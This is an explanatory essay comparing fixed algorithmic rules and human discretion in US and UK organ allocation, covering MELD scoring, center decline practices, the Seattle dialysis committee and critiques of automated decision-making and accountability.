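# Human Discretion and Fixed Rules in Organ Allocation: Legitimacy, Accountability and Lessons for AI Decisions

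## How donated organs are allocated and where people still decide

Organ allocation is the process of choosing which patient on a waiting list receives a deceased donor's organ. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a computer uses published criteria to produce a new ranking of waiting patients for each organ, and doctors and organ-recovery staff then act on the ranking. There are far fewer organs than patients who need them. According to *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, American surgeons performed 41,119 transplants from deceased donors in 2024. More than 100,000 people were on the national waiting list in May 2025, and on average 13 people a day die waiting.

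Suppose a computer ranks patients for a donated liver, and the surgeon treating the fourth patient is convinced that the blood tests used in the ranking understate how ill that patient is. Under US policy, the surgeon cannot move the patient up but can ask a panel of colleagues for a higher score. The coordinator offering the liver is not allowed to skip to the fourth patient either. But if the surgeons treating the first three patients all turn the liver down, the fourth patient gets the offer. The formula therefore sets the order of offers, but people decide much of what happens next. This leaves open whether anyone should be able to change the order in a single case and, if nobody can, who answers to a patient badly served by the formula.

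### The institutions

Congress founded the American system with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). The network keeps the national waiting list and runs the matching computer. Hospitals and organ-recovery organizations must join it to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* explains. The network's Board of Directors sets allocation policy, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services oversees its work, according to the OPTN's membership policies. In practice, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency in the Secretary's department, carries out this oversight.

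From 1986 until recently, a single nonprofit contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing, ran the network for HRSA. GAO reports that until Congress changed the law in 2023, the same people sat on the boards of the contractor and the OPTN, so those who set policy also directed the company that carried it out. HRSA has since begun to divide the work. In July 2026 it awarded a separate task order for supporting policy-making and committees, according to HRSA's *Strengthening organ donation and procurement safety*.

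An organ procurement organization (OPO) is a nonprofit that recovers organs from deceased donors in its area and offers them to hospitals. There were 55 OPOs in November 2025. A transplant center is a hospital program that lists patients, reports their data, and accepts or declines organs for them; 252 hospitals had at least one. If an OPO or a center breaks policy, the OPTN can review a corrective plan, put the member on probation, or recommend that the Secretary end its participation in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs. The federal agency that runs those programs can also suspend payment to the member or decertify it. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported in October 2026 that a Florida judge had cleared the way for a new federal rule meant to remove poorly performing OPOs.

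The United Kingdom concentrates most of these tasks in one public body, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which keeps the registry, develops the algorithms with advisory groups of clinicians and patients, and makes the offers. It works on a smaller scale, with four or five donors a day and about 7,400 people waiting in March 2024, according to NHSBT's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, a public record from June 2025. Before the algorithms, the British service offered each organ to the center closest to the donor's hospital, and that center chose the patient. NHSBT describes the old process as neither equitable nor transparent.

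### From referral to a place in the ranking

Patients are first referred for a transplant, usually to the nearest hospital that performs the operation, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). OPTN policies govern only member hospitals, OPOs and tissue-typing laboratories, according to HRSA's *Policies*, so they don't bind the family doctor or local specialist who makes the referral. *Saving More Lives and Enhancing Equity with Deceased Donor Organ Allocation Policies*, part of a 2022 report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, lists uneven referral among the causes of unequal access that arise before a computer ranks patients.

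The center then evaluates the patient and decides whether to add them to the waiting list. The federal regulation *Allocation of organs* (eCFR) gives the OPTN the goal of setting standard minimum criteria for listing that are objective and measurable "to the extent possible". Centers still differ. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told the Associated Press that a patient who hears "no" at one center can sometimes get a transplant at another. Some criteria concern the patient's conduct. The National Academies report that heart candidates who smoke must give up nicotine for several months before listing, and that current alcohol or drug abuse rules out a liver transplant. A center that decides against listing must tell the patient in writing within ten business days. The network's policy book, OPTN (2024), requires the notice to state the outcome but does not list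 a reason among the required contents.

Once a patient is on the list, the center supplies the data used to rank the patient, under detailed rules. Two health professionals must independently report the patient's blood type, from samples drawn on two occasions, before the patient can appear in any ranking. For a heart patient, the center must submit a justification form with test results and current treatments, and keep the source documents for every laboratory value. If the center lets the form lapse, the patient drops to status 6, the lowest, or to status 5 if also waiting for another organ. The center may mark a patient as temporarily inactive, which stops all organ offers to that patient.

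Transplant centers do not set a patient's score or status directly. For livers, the computer uses blood tests to calculate a MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) score, which estimates the patient's risk of death without a transplant. For hearts, status depends largely on treatment. For instance, a patient on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs qualifies for status 1. Doctors choose the treatment, so their clinical decisions can change a patient's rank. If a center thinks the standard criteria understate a patient's need, it can request a higher priority, called an exception, which a review board of transplant professionals approves or denies.

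### From the match run to the operating room

Donation begins at the donor's hospital. Federal conditions for hospitals, published in the eCFR, require staff to work with the local organ procurement organization (OPO) to identify possible donors, and to maintain those donors while organs are tested and placed. The OPO judges whether the donor is medically suitable, asks the family for consent, and enters the donor's details in the matching system.

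A match run is the ranked list of eligible patients that a computer produces for one donated organ. The computer removes patients whose size or blood type rules the organ out, then sorts the rest by the criteria for that organ. Earlier human decisions affect the list, although no one exercises judgment during the match run itself. The responsible surgeon has already recorded the acceptable donor weight for each liver patient, and a center can specify that a patient will not take organs from donors with certain infections. A patient may therefore be missing from a match run because of a preference the center entered long before.

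The OPO must make its offers in the order of the match run. This is the strictest rule in the process, but it has exceptions. A family may direct an organ to a named recipient. A hospital may transplant an organ into someone who was not on the match run if it documents why, and the OPTN's explicitly non-exhaustive list of acceptable reasons includes preventing waste. When two patients qualify for a heart-liver or lung-liver combination from the same donor, the OPO may offer the liver to either. Otherwise, giving an organ to anyone but the next patient is out-of-sequence allocation, which is against policy. The Alliance, an organization for donation professionals, reminds OPOs that no variance for faster placement is currently in force.

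The center with the highest-ranked patient generally has an hour to study the donor information and answer. A center further down has 30 minutes once its patient becomes the leading candidate. If a center misses the deadline, the OPO may move on to the next candidate. The policy leaves "the final decision whether to transplant the organ" to the surgeon or physician responsible for the patient and sets no formula for it. A center may not accept a liver for one patient and then give it to another. If the intended recipient cannot use the organ, the center must release it for others on the list and explain why to the OPTN.

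### The right to decline

Allocation systems deliberately leave transplant centers free to refuse an organ. Federal regulation requires the OPTN to preserve each center's ability to decline an offer. At NHS Blood and Transplant, too, an algorithm produces the list but clinicians at the center decide whether to accept, and if they judge the match a poor one, the organ goes to the next patient. They can have good reasons to decline, such as a patient who has an infection that night or a kidney with extra arteries that the surgeon has little experience in joining.

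Doctors often use their freedom to decline organs. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*, a 2022 review, brings together two large American studies in which most organs did not go to the first-ranked patient. Centers accepted 6,302 of 19,703 hearts (32.0 percent) and 8,882 of 23,740 livers (37.4 percent) for the first-ranked candidate. The heart data run from 2007 to 2017, before the OPTN redrew the heart statuses in 2018, so today's rate may be different. *Radical Transparency to Improve Equity in the Kidney Allocation System*, a 2023 article, reports that more than 80 percent of kidneys go to someone who did not have the highest priority.

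A transplant center with several patients near the top of a match run can choose among them by declining the kidney for those ranked above the patient it prefers. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys* (King, Husain and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 geographically isolated centers, where competition from neighboring centers should matter less and the choice among patients is more clearly the center's. Across 26,579 offers, from 3,136 donors to 4,668 recipients, the centers placed kidneys below their highest-priority candidate 68 percent of the time. Lower-quality kidneys were more likely to go to lower-ranked candidates. That fits a medical explanation, since a marginal kidney may suit an older patient and not a younger one, but it does not show that every such decision had a medical reason.

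Refusing an organ offer may harm the patient who is waiting. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* (Husain, King and colleagues, 2019) followed 280,041 kidney candidates who had received at least one offer. About 30 percent died or left the list without a transplant, while those who did get a kidney had received a median of 17 offers over 422 days. Refusals cannot account for all of those deaths, because some patients were probably too ill for any of the kidneys on offer. The heart study is more worrying, because each 10 percent increase in a center's adjusted acceptance rate was associated with a 27 percent lower death rate on its waiting list, with no worse survival five years after transplant. This association does not prove that accepting more hearts prevents deaths, since centers that accept more may do other things well too. Still, acceptance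 for first-ranked patients ranged from 12.3 to 61.5 percent between centers after adjustment for donor, candidate and geography, and medical need seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Centers have no duty to tell candidates about offers they declined on their behalf, so a patient may never learn of them. Because offers go to centers rather than patients, some are made for candidates who have already died. The National Academies report that, from 2008 to 2015, this happened at least once with 14 to 20 percent of the deceased-donor kidneys that were eventually transplanted. The computer had ranked these candidates correctly on the data it held, but nobody had updated the data to show that they had died.

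### A separate scheme for each organ

US regulation requires a separate allocation policy for each organ, and NHSBT also keeps a separate scheme for each. The schemes differ partly for medical reasons. Dialysis can keep a kidney patient alive for years, but no comparable machine exists for a patient with a failing liver. The four most common American schemes appear below, with GAO's breakdown of transplants and the National Academies' figures for preservation.

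| Organ | Share of deceased-donor transplants, 2024 | What chiefly decides the ranking | Longest preservation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 52% | Waiting time, with weight also for immune compatibility, childhood, earlier living donation and distance | 24–36 hours |
| Liver | 26% | Risk of death without a transplant, and distance | 8–12 hours |
| Heart | 11% | One of six adult statuses, largely according to treatment, and distance | 4–6 hours |
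| Lung | 8% | A composite score from 0 to 100, which includes expected survival with and without a transplant | 4–6 hours |

Most allocation algorithms do not learn as they run. Some are sorting rules, which place status 1 before status 2 and a nearby hospital before a distant one. Others are regression formulas. Statisticians use the records of past patients to estimate how much each factor, such as a blood value or a diagnosis, raises or lowers the chance of death, and they publish the resulting weights. The weights stay fixed until a committee replaces them. Those for lung patients' survival are in the text of OPTN policy, and HRSA lists changes to them with an effective date, like any other amendment. In Britain, NHSBT loads the agreed rules into a commercial "rules engine", a program that applies fixed instructions to the donor's and patients' data. The liver version in use in June 2025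 dated from March 2018, and the intestinal one from August 2013. Anyone with the policy and the data could in principle work out the same ranking by hand.

### Discretion, rules and accountability

Discretion is a person's freedom to decide an individual case on their own judgment, either within the rules or against them. The rules allow a surgeon to decline a kidney, but an organ procurement organization (OPO) breaks them if it passes over the next patient to save time.

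How much discretion a provision leaves depends a good deal on its form. A rule's content is fixed in advance. For example, offers go out in match-run order, and a center has one hour to answer. The person applying a rule only has to check the facts. A standard requires someone to decide what it means in each case. The federal requirement that allocation policies rest on "sound medical judgment" is a standard, as is the OPTN's condition that an organ for a patient outside the match run be "safe and appropriate for the candidate". Provisions often mix the two. The federal regulation calls for rankings by objective medical criteria, which sounds like a rule, but only "to the extent possible".

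People use judgment when they write an allocation formula, because they have to decide which factors it counts and how much weight each one gets. NHS Blood and Transplant used simulations to help set the weights, and took the results to a working group of clinicians, scientists, statisticians, managers and patient representatives. In the United States, the rules are revised often. HRSA lists ten changes to OPTN policy that took effect between February and November 2025, and reports that the Board approved two more policies, on patient safety and the experience of donor families, on November 6, 2026. In October 2024 the OPTN removed race and hepatitis C from the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), a 0 to 100 percent scale on which higher values mean shorter expected kidney function. This use of discretion in writing a rule changed the rating of donor kidneys across the country at once. A surgeon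 deciding whether to accept one of those kidneys has discretion only in applying the system, for one patient, and the patient may never see a record of the decision.

A decision is legitimate when the people it affects, including those who lose by it, have reason to accept it. Whether they actually trust it is a separate question, since patients may trust a surgeon who plays favorites or distrust a formula that treats them fairly.

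Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A center that releases an accepted liver must give the OPTN a reason, and the OPTN can sanction it. But a center that declines a kidney for a patient does not have to tell the patient, so the person with the most at stake cannot question the decision. Formulas also make accountability difficult. A patient who asks why she ranked fourth can get an exact answer from the published criteria, but the surgeon and the OPO did not write them, and the committee that did never considered her case.

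Defenders of fixed rules argue that nobody should change the published order for an individual patient, because when the same rule applies to everyone, even patients who miss out have a reason to accept the result. Critics argue that fixed rules weaken accountability, because debatable choices are hidden in a formula and nobody has to justify the outcome to the patient it harms. Others would use a rule for ordinary cases and allow exceptions only through a review board that must explain and answer for its decisions.

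## The case for fixed rules

### Choosing patients without a rule

The best-known American experiment in choosing patients case by case involved dialysis, not transplants. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist in Seattle, devised a tube that let doctors connect a patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly. People with permanent kidney failure could now live for years, but machines were scarce. The center that opened in Seattle in January 1962 had three, enough for about nine patients, according to *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010). Doctors first screened out medically unsuitable candidates. The county medical society then left the choice among the rest to seven unpaid, anonymous citizens: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon.

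Alexander (1962) described the committee's work in *Life* magazine. The doctors told the committee that it had no guidelines to follow. On the doctors' advice, it ruled out children and anyone over 45. It then ruled out people from other states, because Washington's taxpayers had paid for the research. For everyone else, it listed factors to consider, including sex, marital status, number of dependents, income, net worth, education, occupation and emotional stability. Members weighed these as they saw fit. The minister favored candidates with young children. The labor leader did not care about a man's job or education but thought he should have some religion. Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, calls the main criterion "social worth", meaning the patient's expected contribution to society.

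Alexander reconstructed one meeting from members' memories. The committee had five candidates for two places. The housewife on the committee pointed out that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of moral strength. The labor leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a very young widow with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. It rejected the chemist, the accountant and a housewife whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle.

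Bioethicists condemned the practice as discriminatory. In a 1967 law review article that Sanford quotes, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of judging people by middle-class suburban values, and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They considered several other ways of choosing and could not say which was best, but they preferred any of them to ad hoc comparisons of candidates' social worth. The committee itself had discussed drawing straws. More money eventually made the committee unnecessary. By 1971 the center could afford to treat every eligible patient referred to it, and in 1972 Congress extended federal coverage to most people with kidney failure, but nobody has found a similar solution to the shortage of organs.

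Defenders of fixed rules see several faults in the Seattle method. Two equally ill people could get different answers because they came up in different months against different rivals, or because, as Alexander noted, one had a doctor who wrote better case histories. A rule treats like cases alike. Members could also favor people who resembled themselves without noticing it, and a rule that ignores church attendance leaves no room for that. The committee also had to decide whether children count for more than education, and it did so in private with particular candidates in front of it. Those who write a published rule make that choice once and in the open, before anyone knows which patients will gain from it.

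Fixed rules also make mistakes easier to identify. A rejected candidate in Seattle could not show that the committee had decided wrongly, because there was no standard for a right decision. If a rule puts the sickest patient first and the organ goes to someone else, anyone with the records can see that the rule was not followed and ask why.

However, the Seattle committee did have some fixed rules, and they were not obviously fair. The residence requirement eliminated the committee's first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighboring state, and one member admitted that the requirement was arbitrary. A rule can be public and consistent and still sort people by something that should not matter. The case for fixed rules therefore also depends on which criteria the rules use.

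### What the Final Rule asks for

For organs, the federal government insisted on medical criteria. In April 1998, the health department published the regulation that transplant professionals call the Final Rule, which it amended in 1999. According to the rule's preamble in the Federal Register (1998), the department would set goals and leave the specific policies to the transplant community. The 1998 version already required all transplant centers to use objective and measurable criteria.

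The current text in the eCFR requires the OPTN to rank patients from most to least medically urgent. If the ranking uses categories, there must be enough of them to separate patients whose urgency differs substantially. Where a patient lives or is listed may not affect priority, except to the extent that other aims, such as avoiding waste, require it. None of these provisions makes income, family size or character a factor in priority.

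The regulation also addresses departures from the criteria. When HHS, the federal health department, announced the 1999 amendments, it called compliance with standardized criteria "fundamental to fairness." It wanted the OPTN to be able to stop organs from going to the wrong patients because of incorrect status descriptions. The OPTN must give the Secretary data on patients whose urgency was misclassified and on patients whom centers wrongly kept off the list. Seattle could not have produced such figures because it had no correct classification to compare its decisions with.

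Ranking patients by objective criteria does not make the whole process objective. Jonsen (2012), in *The Ethics of Organ Transplantation*, points out that someone must still judge whether each patient is suitable for a transplant, including whether the patient will keep up with treatment afterwards, which leaves "much room for clinician bias". Emotional stability, which interested the Seattle committee, is still considered at this stage, before the computer ranks anyone.

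### How MELD ranks liver patients

Liver allocation is the clearest example of a formula taking over the ranking. Until 2002, a patient's place on the liver waiting list depended on a broad urgency status, based partly on doctors' assessments and, for the most urgent patients, on whether they were in intensive care. Within each status, patients of the same blood type ranked mostly by waiting time. A very sick patient could therefore be passed over for a healthier one who had joined the list earlier.

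In February 2002 the OPTN began to rank most adults by MELD instead. Researchers had developed the model for another purpose, to predict survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins around the liver, and had built an early version from just 231 patients. Later studies found that it also predicted death within three months in other groups with liver disease. The original formula is:

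MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a waste product that a failing liver does not clear. INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and it rises when the liver makes too little clotting protein. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, as they often do in severe liver disease. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each doubling of a given test result add the same number of points. Doubling creatinine adds 6.6 points, whether from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 4. Values below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4.

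Take a patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5:

| Blood test | Result | ln(result) | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | 3.0 | 1.099 | 3.78 | 4.15 |
| INR | 1.8 | 0.588 | 11.2 | 6.58 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.5 | 0.405 | 9.57 | 3.88 |
| Constant | | | | 6.43 |
| **Total** | | | | **21.04** |

The patient's score is 21 on the OPTN's scale of 6 to 40. Any center that enters these three results gets the same score, regardless of who the patient and surgeon are. Wright Pinson, then director of the Vanderbilt Transplant Center, told the university medical center's news service that MELD allowed centers to base need on "completely objective criteria" (VUMC, 2007).

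MELD also makes a value choice easy to see. Adler and Axelrod (2016), in *Regulations' Impact on Donor and Recipient Selection for Liver Transplantation*, explain that the policy aims to prevent deaths on the waiting list, not to pick the patients who will live longest after a transplant. They contrast this with protocols for mass casualties, which give priority to the people most likely to survive. People who disagree with giving priority to urgency can at least see that the policy does so, whereas Seattle's candidates had to guess what the committee valued.

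### What happened to deaths and waiting lists

Studies of MELD's introduction mostly compare the years before and after it. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that waiting-list mortality at one European center fell from 18 percent in the year before the change to 10 percent in the year after. It also describes a steady decrease in the United States after 2002.

Comparing patients by race is a more direct test of equal treatment. Cynthia Moylan and colleagues at Duke University compared Americans who joined the liver list between 1996 and 2000, before MELD, with those who joined between 2002 and 2006, under MELD. Duke Health's *Liver Transplantation* reports that 27.0 percent of Black patients and 21.7 percent of white patients in the earlier group died or became too sick for a transplant. In the later group the figures were 26.5 and 22.0 percent, so the gap had hardly narrowed.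 After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, such as additional illnesses, Black patients did significantly worse before MELD but not under it. The adjusted difference in their chance of a transplant also disappeared. Richard Freeman, a surgeon who helped design the system, said in KFF Health News' *New System Eliminates Racial Disparities in Liver Transplants* that its designers had tried to make it "race blind" and seemed to have succeeded.

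That is good evidence that a rule treats like cases alike, but the rule ranks only patients on the list and cannot help those who were never referred. Black patients were still reaching the list with more advanced disease, and the Duke researchers were concerned that too few were reaching it at all.

Before-and-after studies also can't easily separate the effects of a new policy from those of other changes made at the same time. The death rate on a waiting list is especially hard to interpret because centers decide whom to list. Suppose 10 of 100 listed patients die in a year. If centers stop listing the 40 healthiest, none of whom would have died, the death rate rises to 17 percent without one extra death. If they stop listing the sickest, the rate falls without anyone being saved. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival and Waiting List* makes this point about Germany,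 where listing practice changed after MELD was introduced. The total number of deaths there stayed about the same over a decade, while deaths per transplant rose.

The 2002 reform reduced doctors' influence over status, but it also replaced a rule that favored long waits, which was itself fixed and very objective, with one that favored urgency. If fewer patients died, the reason may be the better criterion rather than the loss of discretion, and these studies cannot separate the two. They support the claim that a well-chosen rule can improve on a poor one, which is weaker than the claim that rules improve on judgment.

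### Correcting the formula

The Duke study also found that women did worse than men under MELD, and the main reasons are now fairly clear. Women tend to have less creatinine in their blood than men with equally poor kidney function. If the patient in the table were a woman with the same kidney function but a creatinine of 1.2, her score would be 19 instead of 21. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* (2025), which followed 25,943 German patients, found that women's chance of a transplant was 11 percent lower than men's under the older system and 23 percent lower after MELD replaced it. It named two causes besides creatinine: men received extra points for special conditions more often, and shorter patients, who are more often women, were less likely to get a liver.

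The OPTN has revised the formula twice. It added blood sodium in 2016 and introduced MELD 3.0 in July 2023. The new version gives every woman 1.33 extra points, adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and counts creatinine only up to 3. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives it as:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

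With a sodium of 137 and an albumin of 3.5, the sodium and albumin terms are zero, and the patient in the table scores 21 as a man and 22 as a woman. With a sodium of 132 and an albumin of 2.8, which both indicate worse disease, the scores rise to 24 and 26.

The gain in accuracy was small. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* (2026) reports a concordance of 0.869, against 0.862 for the previous version. Concordance is the probability that, of two patients, the one who dies sooner has the higher score, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The effect on women's survival is uncertain. In *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) compared patients listed shortly before the change with patients listed after it. They concluded that MELD 3.0 had failed to close the gap between the sexes, but their figures are less clear-cut. Survival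 at 180 days was 92.9 percent for women and 93.9 percent for men before the change, and 92.3 and 92.8 percent after it. The gap narrowed by about half, while survival fell slightly for both sexes. It would be hasty to attribute any of these results to the formula.

The episode offers some support for fixed rules. Because MELD applied the same error to every woman on the list, researchers could measure it, trace it to creatinine and propose a numerical correction. If hundreds of surgeons had each underestimated women's illness in their own way, the pattern would have been much harder to prove and there would have been no single place to fix it. But the Duke findings came out in 2008 and the correction did not take effect until 2023, so the formula consistently disadvantaged women for another 15 years.

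Another difficulty is that MELD leaves out age. Among patients with scores above 34, Di Napoli and colleagues reported 180-day survival of 65 percent for those aged 65 and over and 87.5 percent for those aged 18 to 35. The formula can therefore give the same score to two patients with very different risks of dying. A rule that treats like cases alike does so by its own measure of likeness, and someone has to defend that measure.

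### The evidence on human judgment

Outside transplantation, the argument for rules rests on decades of psychological research. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing professionals' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Later reviews of many more studies, some of them medical, reached much the same conclusion, although the two methods often performed about equally well.

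Meehl allowed for exceptions, such as ignoring a formula's prediction that a man will go to the cinema tonight if you know he has just broken his leg. But in a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he argued that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and so lose more accuracy than they gain. A defender of fixed rules can give the same answer to a surgeon who is certain that the score understates how ill a patient is. The surgeon may be right about this patient, but a policy of trusting surgeons whenever they feel certain could still lead to worse choices overall.

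In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, from bias, which is error in a shared direction. When they had an insurance company's underwriters price identical cases, its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. Customers couldn't know this because each saw only one quote, and transplant patients are in a similar position. Centers differ widely in how often they accept hearts for their first-ranked patients, and this variation looks much like noise, although some of it may reflect differences in skill or resources.

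A formula removes noise, because the same inputs always give the same score, but it does not remove bias, as MELD's treatment of women showed. Allocation also involves more than prediction. Meehl's studies could check forecasts against outcomes, such as whether a parolee reoffended. Researchers can check in the same way whether a MELD score predicts death, but they cannot use outcomes to determine whether the patient closest to death ought to come first.

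### What the position must show

Defenders of fixed rules must show both that a formula is consistent and that a patient who loses out could accept its criteria as relevant. Urgency meets the second requirement far better than church attendance or residence in Washington State, but defenders must still give reasons for choosing it.

Supporters of fixed rules must also show that the rule governs the decision in practice. If doctors can raise a patient's rank by changing the treatment or the data, favoritism has only moved to where it is harder to see. The same is true if transplant centers make the real choice when they decide whom to list or which organs to decline.

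The comparison with discretion must also be fair. The Seattle committee is easy to criticize because it had no medical question to answer and no duty to give reasons. Discretion is easier to defend when a transplant surgeon knows something about a patient that the blood tests miss, or when a panel hears the surgeon's evidence and must explain its decision. Defenders of fixed rules have to show that letting such people change the order of patients would do more harm, through inconsistency and favoritism, than the formula does through its errors.

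Finally, somebody has to be responsible for the rule. Making a value choice in the open is only worth something if outsiders can influence it, as the public consultations on kidney allocation were meant to allow, and if those in charge must respond to evidence of a fault. A woman on the liver list in 2015 could have read the formula and the research showing that it underestimated her risk, but she also needed someone with the power to change the formula and a duty to answer her.

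## The case that fixed rules weaken accountability

Critics of fixed rules think the woman on the liver list in 2015, whose surgeon could do nothing about the formula, was in a typical position. They argue that a rule moves human judgment out of the patient's reach rather than removing it, and that the people she does meet are not responsible for the decision. They make four separate arguments, but most of the evidence comes from government offices that award benefits and issue fines, so how well each argument applies to organ allocation is a further question.

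### Discretion moves to people patients never meet

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over decisions about student grants in the Netherlands. Officials once decided for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In the mid-1960s they began using computers, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

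Discretion had not disappeared, because laws contain vague terms and whoever turns a law into software must decide what they mean. The designers of the grant system, for instance, chose a reading of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. The argument is that someone always has to turn a general aim into a working rule, and that the usual controls on officials, such as a superior's signature or an appeal to a court, developed around decisions in single cases. Those controls no longer cover the important choices when they are made in the design of the system. Bovens and Zouridis ask of the designers, "To whom are they accountable?"

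Committees and statisticians also design the formulas for allocating organs, and a patient is unlikely to meet these designers. She may not know what donor limits her own center has entered for her.

The comparison is limited because Bovens and Zouridis were writing about agencies that process large numbers of routine legal decisions, and they expressly excluded health workers. Producing a match run is a lot like processing grant applications, but a surgeon who declines a kidney still exercises the older kind of discretion. Evans and Harris argue in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* that more rules do not automatically mean more control over professionals and may even give them more discretion. In transplantation, the formulas seem to have added decisions made far from the bedside while leaving many bedside decisions in place.

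Defenders of rules can draw the opposite lesson from the Dutch case. Nobody could keep track of how each official judged each student's car or sewing, but outsiders can inspect a single set of rules. Bovens and Zouridis concede much of this. They cite research on similar agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them, and they do not want the old officials back. The OPTN also publishes its policies and consults the public on them, so its committees are easier to question than the Dutch programmers were. This defence of rules is good as long as the committees must consider what patients tell them.

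### Nobody who faces the patient can explain or change the result

The legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), starts from the principle in American law that before a government agency takes away something important, it must tell the person why and give them a chance to be heard. A hearing is worth little if the official conducting it does not know what decided the case or cannot change it. Citron argues that automated systems often leave officials in that position.

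Her main example is the computer system that Colorado used for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that no law authorized, and the state took two years to correct it. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid within six months.

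Citron gives the example of a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the computer system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the facts, or the programmers may have miscoded the definition. The result may also have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question included in the software although no policy required it. Because the system keeps no record of its steps, nobody can tell her which of these explains the decision.

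Colorado's caseworkers reviewed the computer's decisions before issuing them, so they were in a position to catch these errors. Citron attributes their failure to do so largely to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. The caseworkers' approval therefore gave applicants very little protection.

MELD is a much better system than Colorado's because a surgeon can tell a patient exactly how her score was calculated. But the surgeon may be unable to explain why the formula leaves out age, or may think it should include age, and is not answerable for the omission.

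The best reply is that doctors seldom explained their discretionary decisions to patients either. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, who criticize such algorithms, accept in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that physicians traditionally made transplant decisions "without much formal reasoning or accountability". The members of Seattle's committee were anonymous, and American centers still do not have to tell a patient when they decline a kidney for her. A published formula gives patients more to argue with than an anonymous committee or an undisclosed refusal.

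Citron prefers automation to discretion where consistency matters more than judgment, or where human prejudice is a greater danger than misplaced trust in computers. Where officials keep discretion, she wants them to record their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. Her argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that patients used to have more power than as a claim that they used to get better explanations. A doctor who chose between patients may not have explained the choice, but a patient could at least try to change the doctor's mind.

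### A value choice can look like a technical finding

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticizes systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then decide about that person based on the prediction. Courts use such systems to decide whom to detain before trial. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but many crimes never come to light, so developers train the model to predict arrests. If the police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, the model can predict arrests accurately and still misjudge who will commit a crime. The paper uses the term "target-construct mismatch" for this gap between what developers predict and what they care about.

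The premise is that choosing what to predict is a judgment about what matters. Once developers have made that choice, they can present everything else as a question of accuracy, which sounds like a matter for experts. People who would object to the choice may not recognize that it involves values. The UK liver score, for example, counts survival only up to five years, which leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain. Narayanan and colleagues add that when a decision appears data-driven, committees can agree more easily without a long argument over values. Considerations that are hard to calculate tend to be left out. No committee, they suggest, would want to decide how large a penalty to give patients who drank.

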